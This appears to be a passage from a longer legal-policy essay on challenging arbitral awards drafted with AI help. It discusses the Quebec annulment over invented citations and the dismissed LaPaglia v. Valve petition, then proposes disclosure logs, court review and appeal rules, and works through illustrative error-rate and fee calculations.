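Once the arbitrator signs the award in the late-notice dispute, the builder can only ask a court to annul it. The builder can't wait and resist enforcement, because the award doesn't order it to pay anything. The losing sides in the two leading court cases on arbitrators' alleged use of AI were in the same position. Both had claimed money and lost, then alleged that an AI tool had done the arbitrator's work. A California judge dismissed one application in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI. A Quebec judge annulled the other award in April 2026, and Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

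### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) arose from a dispute over C$1,225,000. Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults, signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority in August 2019, but the first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman claimed payment for the time in between, and the authority, now part of Santé Québec, refused.

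The claim fell under a national agreement that ARIHQ, the association that represents such care providers, had negotiated with the health ministry. The agreement required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days, unless the authority and the association both consented in writing to an extension. The authority gave what it called its final refusal on 3 November 2021. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years after the deadline by the authority's count. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten. He heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and in August dismissed the claim because it was too late.

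Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They first argued that it violated public policy, because Quebec's civil code forbids parties to agree on their own limitation period (a deadline for suing) and the legal period for breach of contract is three years. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. Even if the arbitrator had misread the code, a court cannot annul an award for an error of law, including one about a public policy rule. It may annul only if the award's outcome conflicts with fundamental principles. Dismissing a claim for late notice does not conflict with them, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a clause that gave a contractor 120 days to notify a claim.

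The second argument, which relied on five footnotes as evidence, was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure because he had handed part of the decision to an AI tool.

| Authority in the award | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| A 2016 article by Frédéric Bachand on limitation periods | Impossible to find |
| A 2005 Court of Appeal decision on Montreal's manual workers | Does not exist; the reference number belongs to another case |
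| A 2011 Superior Court decision on Yellow Pages Group | Does not exist; the reference number belongs to another case |
| A 2002 Court of Appeal decision on a school board | Does not exist; the reference number belongs to another case |
| A 2018 arbitration award on the CHU Ste-Justine hospital | Does not exist, as a Quebec legal publisher confirmed |

The law firm Gowling WLG counts six authorities because it includes a real labour tribunal decision that the judge also discussed. That decision's reference number is similar to the last one in the table. The decision concerned a 30-day limit in Quebec's Labour Code, so it would not have supported the arbitrator's statement about limits in contracts.

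Santé Québec replied that the law does not list AI use as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but held that the parties were still entitled to a decision by the person they had chosen. He considered writing the award part of that person's job for two reasons. First, people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it, so an arbitrator who delegates the writing loses that check. Second, the duty to keep deliberations secret exists to ensure that an award reflects the arbitrator's opinion and nobody else's. Arbitrators may still use research assistants, translators and help with citations, provided they remain responsible for the text.

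A minor departure from procedure does not justify annulment in Quebec. Once a judge finds a significant breach, the judge weighs its nature in the context of that arbitration, whether it undermines the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. All three factors counted against this award:

- **Nature of the breach.** The arbitrator cited no other legal authority in his own reasoning. Sheehan inferred that he had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.
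- **Integrity.** The breach was likely to damage the parties' confidence in the outcome and in arbitration generally.
- **Effect on the award.** A party could reasonably think that a proper check of the authorities would have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Neither Mayer Brown nor Gowling WLG mentions an appeal in its commentary.

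### What the Quebec court left open

Sheehan did not decide whether Osman's claim was too late. The new arbitrator must apply the same clause to the same dates, and can now rely on the Court of Appeal's real decision about the 120-day clause. Another arbitrator had decided a similar dispute differently, so Osman could win this time, but could lose again after paying for a second arbitration.

On the third factor, the judge found that better research might have changed the arbitrator's mind. That finding is less convincing because he had also found real authority supporting the same result. He could not settle the matter by asking whether the award was right, because Quebec law forbids courts to review the merits.

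Arbitration Matters' *Québec* points out that the outcome of the case also did not depend on whether AI use is itself a ground for annulment. Sheehan wrote that an award might survive if AI played a minimal part or affected a less important issue. His ruling is a trial court's decision under Quebec law, so courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

The evidence that Jeanniot delegated the decision was also weaker than the evidence that he was careless. According to Mayer Brown, he told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, he decided the case and AI supplied only the citations. The false citations prove that nobody checked them, but not who decided that the claim was late. The judge could have annulled the award on the narrower ground that an arbitrator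 who signs legal reasons without opening any of the sources has not done the job.

The ruling would apply differently to the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, because its users agree to a procedure in which AI writes the first draft. A loser would have to show that the human failed to review the draft, a failure Sheehan also found in Jeanniot's case. If the award were fully automated, Sheehan's argument from the parties' choice would help the winner, because the parties chose the machine. He also feared that people would trust justice less if they believed a machine had made the decision, and that concern would remain.

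### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, an online shop owned by Valve Corporation. He claimed that Valve had raised prices by breaking competition law, and he estimated his loss at $3,266.72. Michael Saydah, an American Arbitration Association arbitrator, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024. Saydah rejected LaPaglia's claim on 7 January 2025.

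In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025), LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award. He objected to the joint hearing and the exclusion of an expert report on Valve's market share, and alleged that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. Most of the signs of AI use he cited have other explanations.

| Alleged sign of AI use | Another explanation |
|---|---|
| During a break, the arbitrator mentioned that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article for an aviation club | People may use AI for a club article without using it for an award |
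| He wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos and issued 29 pages 15 days after the last brief | Two pages a day is manageable for someone who has just heard the case |
| The award contained statements about the game Roblox, a Sony and Microsoft partnership, and Chinese competition, with no source in the record | He may have known these things or looked them up himself |
| ChatGPT thought that the text was probably AI-generated | ChatGPT may have been wrong |

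The third sign, text about facts that neither side raised, is the strongest, because language models often add plausible background. But an arbitrator who searches the web alone can make the same mistake.

The ChatGPT test adds very little evidence. A law clerk working for LaPaglia's lawyer asked ChatGPT who had written the paragraph about Roblox, and its answer listed awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisation. All of these are common in hurried human writing. ChatGPT also has no record of what it has written for other users. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, cited this test as one reason for doubt in *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025).

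Even a purpose-built detector would need a known error rate. Suppose that AI writes 20 of every 100 awards, and that the detector flags 80% of those and 20% of the awards written by people. It would flag 16 awards by AI and 16 by people, so a flagged award would be equally likely to have come from either. A flag alone would not meet the ordinary civil standard of proof, which requires a fact to be more likely than not.

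According to Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, Valve argued that nothing showed the arbitrator had used AI, and that odd phrasing and factual slips also occur in human writing. Valve added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own arbitration lawyer for submitting citations that AI had invented. The petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy traced the words to an annotation printed with the case, which a legal AI company had reproduced on its website.

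In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the application for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on any of this. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself entitle anyone to bring such an application in federal court. The applicant also needs either a question of federal law or a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states.

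LaPaglia had neither basis for federal jurisdiction. His original claim involved federal competition law, but a judge deciding jurisdiction may look only at the application to annul, and his concerned the arbitration agreement and the evidence. The award was for zero dollars. LaPaglia argued that the legal fees he would win in a new arbitration would exceed $75,000, but he gave no estimate in his application and had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages.

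In February 2025, before LaPaglia filed his application, Valve asked a state court in Washington to confirm the award. According to Valve, the court confirmed it on 30 June. As of June 2026, Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), a page that tracks coverage of the case, listed nothing after the dismissal. The case therefore leaves open whether an American arbitrator who relies on AI exceeds their powers. It also shows that consumers who apply to the wrong court may run out of time to try another, because the Act allows a losing party three months to give notice of an application to annul.

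### Proving AI use when the citations are real

Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented authorities. In the Quebec case, Santé Québec argued that the court needed an expert before it could find that AI had been used, but Sheehan held that looking up the reference numbers was enough. If the tool had found real decisions, or if the arbitrator had deleted the false ones before signing, the award might have stood. Checking references can expose careless arbitrators, but not those who let AI decide the case and then tidy up the text.

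A party therefore has to ask about AI early. At the first procedural meeting, it can request an order stating which tools the arbitrator may use, for which tasks, and what the arbitrator must disclose. Mayer Brown recommends having this discussion at the start of each dispute instead of when the parties draft the arbitration clause, because the technology changes quickly. Existing disclosure rules are a weak substitute for such an order. The Silicon Valley guidelines, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb quotes, cover AI output "outside the record", so an arbitrator could conclude that they don't cover an AI analysis based only on the parties' own documents.

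A party that becomes suspicious during the case should act before the award, because it can't have the arbitrator disqualified afterwards. Adams and Reese, another law firm, explains that several sets of American Arbitration Association rules allow the disqualification of an arbitrator who fails to perform their duties diligently and in good faith.

After the award, the loser can ask the arbitrator and the institution what tools were used and when. The arbitrator may refuse because deliberations are secret. Sheehan used that secrecy as a reason to forbid delegation, so it would be odd if it also prevented anyone from finding out about delegation. A court could order disclosure of how the arbitrator produced the award while keeping secret why the arbitrator preferred one side. If the records mix the process with the reasoning, the judge could read them privately first.

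Institutions could make such requests easier to answer by keeping a log that records, for each AI tool, the version, the documents the arbitrator uploaded, the output and the time. The log would also keep the text of the award from immediately before and after the arbitrator used the tool. Jeanniot could have supported his account with a saved copy of the complete award, dated before the AI tool added the authorities.

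Two Canadian immigration cases show why evidence of how a decision was made matters. The Federal Court dismissed applicants' complaints that officers had used Chinook, a government program that displays case information. Santé Québec relied on these rulings, but Sheehan pointed out that the evidence in those cases showed an officer had made the decision. The government also described Chinook as an Excel-based tool with no AI or decision-making algorithm.

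A log can show that an arbitrator had a document open for forty minutes, but not that the arbitrator thought about it. A log on the institution's platform also wouldn't record the use of a chatbot on the arbitrator's own phone. Institutions could require arbitrators to sign a statement about their use of outside tools, which would at least make concealment a clear breach of duty.

Under American law, the party who wants an award annulled must prove the ground for annulment. This is hard for a loser who can't see the arbitrator's files. But moving the burden to the winner would also be unfair, because the winner can't see the files either and may have done nothing wrong. It would also encourage losers to allege AI use.

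A staged rule would work better. The loser would first have to point to something specific in the award, such as an authority that doesn't exist or a factual finding with no source in the record. A chatbot's opinion about the writing style would not count. The institution would then have to produce its log, and the loser would still have to prove delegation with that evidence. If the institution had promised to keep a log and could not produce one, the judge could treat that as evidence for the loser. The winner would then suffer in part for the institution's failure, but could have checked its record-keeping before agreeing to use that institution.

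### Objections that do not depend on who wrote the award

The losing party may not need to prove that the arbitrator used AI. Mayer Brown explains how this could work in England, where a court may annul an award for a serious irregularity that causes substantial injustice. If an arbitrator relies on an authority that neither side had a chance to address, the losing party can object that the procedure was unfair, whether the authority came from a chatbot, a faulty database or the arbitrator's memory. In *P v. D* (2019), the High Court set aside an award because it rested on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness.

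In England, the losing party must also show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the irregularity. A court applying that test to the ARIHQ award would have to consider the real decision on the 120-day clause, so the outcome would be less certain than in Quebec. Osman and ARIHQ had argued that the arbitrator violated their right to be heard, but they withdrew this argument at the hearing. That argument would have allowed the judge to annul the award without inferring who wrote it.

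In England, it also matters who first cited an invented authority. If it appeared in the opponent's brief, a party that could have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence may lose the right to object later. Checking a citation takes minutes, so this rule is strict for parties that didn't check. It doesn't apply when the authority first appears in the final award. If a party knowingly submits invented authorities, its opponent may also be able to object on grounds of fraud, but proving deliberate deception requires strong evidence.

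Mayer Brown suggests that a French court could similarly annul an international award because the arbitrator did not carry out the mandate, or because the award relied on decisive material the parties never debated. The firm also cites France's rule that arbitrators must be natural persons, but it is part of domestic arbitration law, so it gives less support to a challenge against an international award.

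The other rulings in Mayer Brown's survey concern lawyers who submitted invented authorities to courts, so they do not test these predictions. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), a US appeals court fined two lawyers over at least two dozen invented citations, and in *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026), the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal because the briefs were so unreliable. Mayer Brown counts about 50 English cases that have considered the problem. A&O Shearman, another law firm, adds a case in which a Dubai court noted AI errors in a witness statement before sending the dispute to arbitration.

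The rulings support a strict duty to check citations, but they offer much less guidance on arbitrators, because the consequences fall on different people. A court that fines a lawyer punishes the person who failed to check. If a court annuls an award, the winner loses it because of the arbitrator's mistake, and both sides may have to pay for a new arbitration.

### Courts that must approve every award

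The Quebec and California judges considered these awards only because a losing party brought them to court, which many losing parties will never do. LaPaglia estimated his loss at about $3,267, less than many lawyers would charge to challenge an award. A legislature could protect losing parties who don't go to court by requiring a court to approve every AI-made award before anyone can enforce it.

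Court approval helps most in bulk claims against consumers, such as claims for unpaid bills. A debtor who ignores the arbitration will probably ignore the award too, so nobody will object. A judge who sees every award could at least ask whether the debtor received notice and whether the contract contained an arbitration clause.

However, court approval does not necessarily mean closer scrutiny. A Quebec court applies the same grounds whether it is asked to confirm an award or annul it, and it cannot review the merits. If a legislature made confirmation compulsory without changing the grounds, a judge would have to approve an award based on a misreading of the contract. With thousands of awards to approve, the judge would also be vulnerable to automation bias.

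In the illustrative example of checking AI drafts, 80 of 1,000 signed awards reach the wrong result. If a judge divides 100 hours equally among the 1,000 awards, each gets six minutes. That is enough time to check whether the parties received notice and, with software, whether the cited authorities exist, but far too little to read a construction contract.

The judge could instead spend two hours on each of 50 awards chosen at random. On average, four of them would be wrong, so the review would help four losing parties but miss the other 76. The court could mainly use the sample to estimate the system's overall error rate, though not very precisely. If the judge found four wrong awards in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 2% to 19%.

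A sensible law would have software and court staff check every award for notice, consent and genuine citations, and have judges read a random sample in full. Judges could catch misread contracts in the sample only if the legislature let them examine the merits, which most arbitration laws forbid. Two large companies that chose arbitration for speed and privacy would have good reason to object to such a review. It is easier to justify where one side wrote the arbitration clause and the other accepted it by clicking through online terms.

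### Which mistakes a court would reach

The same illustrative figures also give an estimate of how many wrong awards a court could annul in ordinary annulment cases. Of the 1,000 drafts, 200 had the wrong result. Suppose each of the five types of error in the test with planted mistakes accounts for 40 of these, and arbitrators catch each type at the rate found in that test. The 80 wrong awards they sign would then break down as follows.

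| Mistake | Wrong awards signed | What a court could do if the loser applies |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 0 | Annul, if the citation was central to the reasoning |
| Wrong arithmetic | 4 | Correct an evident miscalculation in some countries |
| Misread contract clause | 20 | Nothing |
| Real authority that does not support the point | 28 | Usually nothing |
| Defence left out | 28 | Possibly annul, if the omission denied the loser a fair hearing |

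Courts are best at finding citations to decisions that don't exist, a mistake that careful arbitrators already catch. A judge can establish that a cited decision doesn't exist without forming any view of the law. But to find that a real decision doesn't support the arbitrator's point, the judge has to read it and assess the legal argument, which is close to the merits review that annulment excludes.

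An annulment court also does not catch an absurd award that correctly applies the contract, and it may cancel an award that reached the right result. For example, Osman's claim may have been too late, in which case the new arbitrator could dismiss it again, this time with accurate footnotes.

In the illustration, 48 of the 80 wrong awards contain a misread clause or an authority that doesn't support the point. Annulment offers the losing parties in those cases almost nothing, even if they apply on time and can show exactly where the arbitrator went wrong. Such mistakes can be corrected only if the parties have agreed to allow an appeal.

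## Providing an appeal to human judges or arbitrators

A merits appeal can correct misreadings of clauses and misuse of authorities, which annulment leaves in place. It is available only if the parties agreed to it or a statute provides for it.

### Why the appeal usually stays inside the arbitration

Under the Federal Arbitration Act, *Hall Street* prevents parties from using a contract clause to have a court correct mistakes in an award. The appeals court in that case had treated the review terms as severable, so the rest of the arbitration agreement survived without them. Companies that put such a clause into a contract for AI-made awards could therefore be bound by the award without the protection they had agreed on against its errors.

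State law offers another route. In the opinion, which FindLaw publishes, Justice Souter noted that parties might enforce an award under a state statute or common law, where wider review is arguable. Texas courts accepted this in *Nafta Traders v. Quinn*, where the contract denied the arbitrator any authority to make a reversible error of law. A serious legal mistake therefore exceeded the arbitrator's powers, which is a ground for court review. *The New AAA/ICDR Appellate Rules Need Careful Consideration*, a comment by the law firm Dykema, warns that the outer limits of this approach are unsettled. In England, section 69 of the Arbitration Act 1996 lets a party appeal to a court on a point of English law, with the court's permission or the other side's agreement, unless the parties have excluded the right.

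Keeping the appeal inside the arbitration is safer. The parties agree that the first award will not be final until the time for appeal has passed, and that a second tribunal's decision will replace it if someone appeals. A court then reviews only one final award, on the usual narrow grounds. *Hall Street* limits what parties can ask of a court but does not stop them from hiring a second tribunal.

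### What the American appeal rules offer

Anderson Kill's *Appellate Procedures in Arbitration* (2023) covers the appeal rules of three American institutions, the AAA-ICDR, JAMS and CPR. The table compares the American Arbitration Association's *Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules* (2013), which the association still lists as current, with JAMS's *Arbitration Appeal Procedures* (2025).

| Feature | American Arbitration Association | JAMS |
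|---|---|---|
| Who can appeal | Parties who agreed to the rules, except under most standard-form consumer contracts | Parties who agreed to the procedures in writing, at any time |
| Deadline | 30 days after the parties receive the award | 14 days after the award becomes final under JAMS rules |
| Who decides | Three arbitrators, or one if the parties agree | Three arbitrators, or one if the parties agree |
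| Errors of law | Those that are material and prejudicial | As the first-level appeal court in that jurisdiction would treat them |
| Errors of fact | Findings that are clearly erroneous | As the first-level appeal court in that jurisdiction would treat them |
| New evidence | None | Evidence the arbitrator wrongly excluded, or other evidence for good cause |
| Time for a decision | 30 days after the last brief, with a possible extension | 30 days after the last papers or oral argument, unless there is good cause for more |
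| Filing fee | $6,000, plus the panel's fees and expenses | A filing fee, but the procedures give no amount |

Neither panel can send the case back to the first arbitrator. This suits AI-made awards, because the same AI system might repeat its mistake.

In the late-notice dispute, the builder's best argument on appeal would be that the draft made an error of law by overlooking section 245 of the *Restatement*, since the owner's portal had failed. But under the American Arbitration Association's rules, a party may not raise an issue on appeal that it did not raise in the arbitration, so a builder who had argued only that the clause was unfair would have no basis for its appeal. The appeal would also fail if no legal rule excused the delay, unless the parties had given the panel power to decide by fairness.

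The rules for the AI Arbitrator don't provide for an appeal on the merits. In its published answer on what happens if the AI "gets it wrong", the American Arbitration Association relies on the human arbitrator to find and correct mistakes before signing. Parties could apparently agree to add the association's appeal rules, since these cover any award made under its auspices. They would also have to ask for fuller reasons, because the AI Arbitrator writes an award with "brief reasoning", while the association's model appeal clause calls for a reasoned award. An appeal panel can't easily find a legal error when the reasons are brief.

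The appeal would also be slow and expensive compared with the original case. The standard timetable allows 21 days for the appellant's brief, 21 for the answer, 10 for the reply and 30 for the decision, which adds up to 82 days, or almost 12 weeks. An AI Arbitrator case without a counterclaim or extensions takes about nine weeks, plus the time the parties take to comment on the summaries. The $6,000 filing fee for the appeal is more than twice the $2,500 that the claimant paid for the whole first decision. The American Arbitration Association developed the appeal rules for large, complex cases, but the AI Arbitrator mostly handles small ones.

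Under the same rulebook, parties who distrust the AI system may instead agree at the start that the award will be advisory only. A party that dislikes the result can reject it and have a human hear the whole case, and neither side may cite the advisory award as evidence. This protects the loser better than an appeal does, but the winner gets nothing enforceable and may have to pay for a second proceeding.

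### Legal rights to a human decision

Some people have a right to human review without having negotiated for one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on an individual. Article 22(3) gives the individual a right to human review when such a decision is permitted on the basis of their explicit consent or a contract.

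| Law | What the person can demand | Could it reach an arbitration? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to state their view, and a way to contest the decision | Probably, if an individual is a party and the award is fully automated |
| UK GDPR, as changed by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same, plus information about the decision | Probably, on the same conditions |
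| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A decision on a complaint to an online platform that qualified staff supervise and that does not rest on automated means alone | No, because it governs the platform's own handling of complaints |

The 2025 Act lets British organisations make automated decisions in more circumstances, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records, but it kept the right to human intervention. It treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so an AI-drafted award would still count as solely automated if a human only signed it. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score was itself a decision where lenders drew strongly on it. An individual could use that reasoning against an arbitrator who signs nearly every AI draft unchanged.

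These rights are weaker than a merits appeal. The GDPR gives a person the right to human intervention by the organisation that controls the data, which in an arbitration would probably be the institution or the arbitrator, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly that human must reconsider the case. The right is also hard to reconcile with the finality of awards, so an institution that offers fully automated awards to individuals should let them ask for human intervention before the award becomes final. Companies don't have this right because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

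### Machine decisions in small court claims

Senior English judges have discussed a similar arrangement for courts. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted in an August 2026 lecture that people would accept "machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance". According to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026), he cited eBay, which he said decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, also thinks automated decisions may become acceptable in low-value civil cases, especially where the parties agree, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*.

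The phrase "at first instance" implies a higher level, where a human judge would be the natural choice. But Vos stressed consent as the safeguard. He doubted whether courts could impose machine-made judgments on unwilling parties, and thought that replacing judges would need legislation. A right of appeal does not fully answer that objection, because a person who never agreed to a machine-made judgment would have to appeal to get the human judge they were entitled to from the start.

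English courts do not currently allow such a system. In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, issued a position statement barring AI tools from determining the outcome of a case (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026). A human judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

In online comments on the American Arbitration Association's plan for an AI Arbitrator, a former judge suggested that the loser could "appeal" the AI's decision to a live arbitrator, at least until people became used to the system. The appellant would pay all the costs and fees if the live arbitrator reached substantially the same result.

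### Reviewing every award or only those that losers appeal

A human check of every award can leave more mistakes than an appeal that only some losers use. For illustration, suppose an institution issues 1,000 awards and 80 of them are wrong, the 8% error rate from the example of checking AI drafts. Human reviewers correct 80% of the wrong awards they see, but also change 5% of the right ones for the worse.

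If they review everything, they correct 64 wrong awards and spoil 46 right ones:

80 − 64 + 46 = 62 wrong awards after 1,000 reviews

Now suppose that losers appeal 60% of the wrong awards and 10% of the right ones. The reviewers see 48 wrong awards and 92 right ones. They correct about 38 and spoil about 5:

80 − 38.4 + 4.6 = 46.2 wrong awards after 140 reviews

Reviewing only the appealed awards leaves about 16 fewer wrong awards than reviewing all of them, and takes about a seventh of the work. The whole difference comes from the 860 awards that nobody appealed. Only 32 of these, less than 4%, are wrong, so reviewing them would correct about 26 mistakes but introduce about 41 new ones.

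A review is therefore worthwhile only if the award is sufficiently likely to be wrong. If *w* is that probability, one review reduces the expected number of wrong awards by:

0.8*w* − 0.05(1 − *w*)

This is positive when *w* is above about 5.9%. In the example, *w* is just above that for the average award, far above it for the average appealed award (34%), and below it for the average unappealed award.

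The result depends heavily on how often reviewers wrongly change correct awards. If they do this to fewer than about 3% of them, reviewing everything leaves fewer mistakes than appeals do, though it still requires 1,000 reviews. An institution can measure this rate with the planted-error tests described earlier. It should not assume that reviewers with a heavy workload will do as well as those with a few appeals. Vos made this point about judges, saying that economic and time pressure would inevitably lead anyone presented with 1,000 machine decisions to approve them.

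The economist Steven Shavell gave the general explanation in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). In his model, the losing party often knows whether the first decision was mistaken, and an appeal court can often verify this. A loser with a good case therefore expects to gain more from an appeal than a loser with a bad one. If the cost of appealing lies between those two expected gains, only the loser with the good case will appeal. The legal system then pays for a second review mainly when the first decision is likely to be wrong. Shavell also showed how the state could charge a fee or offer a subsidy to keep the cost in that range.

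The builder in the late-notice dispute has this kind of knowledge. If it had emailed the owner on day 10 and the award ignored the email, the builder would notice at once, while a reviewer with a thousand files might not. A company with a lawyer would probably also notice a misread clause or a defence the award had left out, if the award gave proper reasons.

Many losers don't have this knowledge, or can't act on it. The third row of the illustrative table below shows the results if losers can't tell a wrong award from a right one and appeal 14% of each. The fourth shows the results if few losers can afford an appeal, so that 5% of the wrong awards and 1% of the right ones are appealed. Numbers are rounded.

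| Review | Awards reviewed | Wrong awards corrected | Right awards spoiled | Wrong awards left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every award | 1,000 | 64 | 46 | 62 |
| Appeals by informed losers | 140 | 38 | 5 | 46 |
| Appeals by losers who can't spot errors | 140 | 9 | 6 | 77 |
| Appeals by the few who can afford it | 13 | 3 | 0 | 77 |

Uninformed losers bring as many appeals as informed ones, but their appeals correct almost no mistakes. In both of the last two rows, reviewing every award works better than allowing appeals. If losers appeal 10% of the right awards, as in the second row, they must also appeal at least 35% of the wrong ones for appeals to work better than reviewing every award.

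*Beyond the Iudex Threshold* (Albert and Brown, 2024) argues that a right to challenge a machine's decision is no substitute for human oversight. The table supports this argument for debt claims against consumers who never respond, but the argument is much weaker for disputes between two construction companies with lawyers.

### Fresh or deferential review

An appeal panel also needs a standard of review. Appeal courts already decide questions of law afresh but usually defer to the trial judge on facts and evidence. *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, by Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel, argues that this deference should end when AI contributes to a finding, so that all AI-assisted court decisions get fresh review. Schlegel says a human judge can explain how they weighed the evidence, but nobody can see how an AI system did. Its training data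 may also contain biases that the appeal court can't examine. And deference rests partly on the trial judge's chance to assess witnesses in person, which an AI system doesn't have.

His point about witnesses is strongest in documents-only arbitration, where the appeal panel can read everything that the AI system read, but it would apply equally to a human arbitrator who decided on documents alone. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer even to findings based on documents, partly because repeating the trial judge's work would use a lot of court resources and add little accuracy. That reasoning assumes that the first decision-maker is good at finding facts, which an institution can test in the case of an AI system.

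Schlegel's contrast between transparent judges and opaque machines is less persuasive. Human judges don't always reveal what persuaded them either, as Cox's argument about uncertain judges shows. The opacity of AI systems justifies testing them, but it doesn't establish that every finding they make is less reliable than a person's.

Schlegel accepts that fresh review would increase the workload of appeal courts and could slow them down. Two arbitrators raised a similar problem with the AI Arbitrator in their comments on the American Arbitration Association's plan. Richard Ziegler expected that thorough human review might leave little cost saving. Peter Kaufman thought that if a human must review a documents-only case anyway, "you might as well have a human arbitrator handle the matter". Their objection is strong against reviewing every draft, which is what they were discussing. It is weaker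 against appeals on request, because the institution needs no human decision in cases that nobody appeals, which make up 86% of cases in the example.

The better standard also depends on who gets a review. Suppose, again for illustration, that deferential reviewers correct only 50% of the wrong awards they see but spoil only 1% of the right ones. The numbers of wrong awards left out of 1,000 would be:

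| Awards reviewed | Fresh review | Deferential review |
|---|---|---|
| Every award | 62 | 49 |
| Only those that informed losers appeal | 46 | 57 |

Deference works better when reviewers look at every award, because most are right and interfering does more harm than good. On appeal, losers have already picked out the doubtful awards, so fresh review works better. At these rates, fresh review is better when more than about 12% of the awards under review are wrong. Schlegel's conclusion is therefore sound for appeals by informed parties, though more because of how losers choose their appeals than because the AI is a black box.

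When an AI system has drafted the award, the panel must also decide whose findings it would be deferring to. Ordinary deference makes sense if the arbitrator read the file and kept a dated note of a provisional view, because a person has then found the facts. If there is no sign of independent work, the panel would be deferring to the AI system.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests a middle course for American government agencies. Under his "deference to audit", courts would check whether an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its expertise. An appeal panel could treat an arbitral institution the same way, deferring to the AI system's findings of fact only if independent auditors had measured its error rate on similar disputes. Using one audit for many appeals would keep costs down.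 However, an error rate doesn't show whether a particular award is wrong. If an audit finds that 3% of awards are wrong, a builder's award could be one of them because the system missed an email, so the panel should still look afresh at any specific mistake that the appellant identifies.

### Fees and who pays them

Shavell's model gives a way to judge whether an appeal fee is too high. If *p* is the chance of winning the appeal, *g* the amount at stake and *C* the cost of appealing, a loser who cares only about the money appeals when:

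*p* × *g* > *C*

In the example, *p* is 80% for a wrong award and 5% for a right one. Suppose each appeal arbitrator works ten hours at $500 an hour. With the American Arbitration Association's $6,000 fee, an appeal costs $21,000 with three arbitrators and $11,000 with one, not counting lawyers' fees.

| Amount at stake | Expected gain if the award is wrong | Expected gain if it is right | Who appeals to three arbitrators | Who appeals to one |
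|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 (the late-notice dispute) | $64,000 | $4,000 | Only losers of wrong awards | Only losers of wrong awards |
| $25,000 | $20,000 | $1,250 | Nobody | Only losers of wrong awards |
| $3,267 (John LaPaglia's estimated loss) | $2,613 | $163 | Nobody | Nobody |

The existing fee works well for the builder but is far too high for a consumer. For a $25,000 claim, the parties should agree in advance to a single appeal arbitrator. The association's rules provide three by default, and after the award the winner has no reason to agree to a cheaper appeal.

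Cost-shifting can help people with small claims. If the losing side pays the whole cost of the appeal, an appellant risks *C* only when the appeal fails, so the condition becomes:

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The loser of a wrong $25,000 award now has an expected gain of $20,000 from appealing and an expected cost of $4,200, so they appeal even when the appeal goes to three arbitrators. If the award was right, the expected gain is $1,250 and the expected cost is $19,950, so the loser does not appeal. The former judge's proposal has much the same effect if a successful appellant gets the money back, but the comment does not specify who would pay in that case.

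Under the American Arbitration Association's appeal rules, an unsuccessful appellant may have to pay the other side's reasonable costs, including legal fees where a statute or the contract provides for them. The panel may also reallocate the costs of the appeal, but a successful appellant can't count on this. The appellant also has to pay a deposit for the panel's fees early in the appeal. A party without $21,000 in cash can't appeal, even if it is almost certain to recover the money.

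Someone would also have to define a "substantially the same" result. If the AI awards a builder $50,000 and the human awards $51,000, few people would call the appeal a success. Washington State has a similar rule for its court-run arbitration of smaller claims, under which a party that demands a new trial and fails to improve its position pays the other side's costs and reasonable legal fees. An arbitration clause could require an improvement of at least 10%. As with AI drafts, the human should reach a provisional result before reading the AI award. Otherwise, the award could pull the human's result toward the AI's, and the appellant could have to pay the costs as a result.

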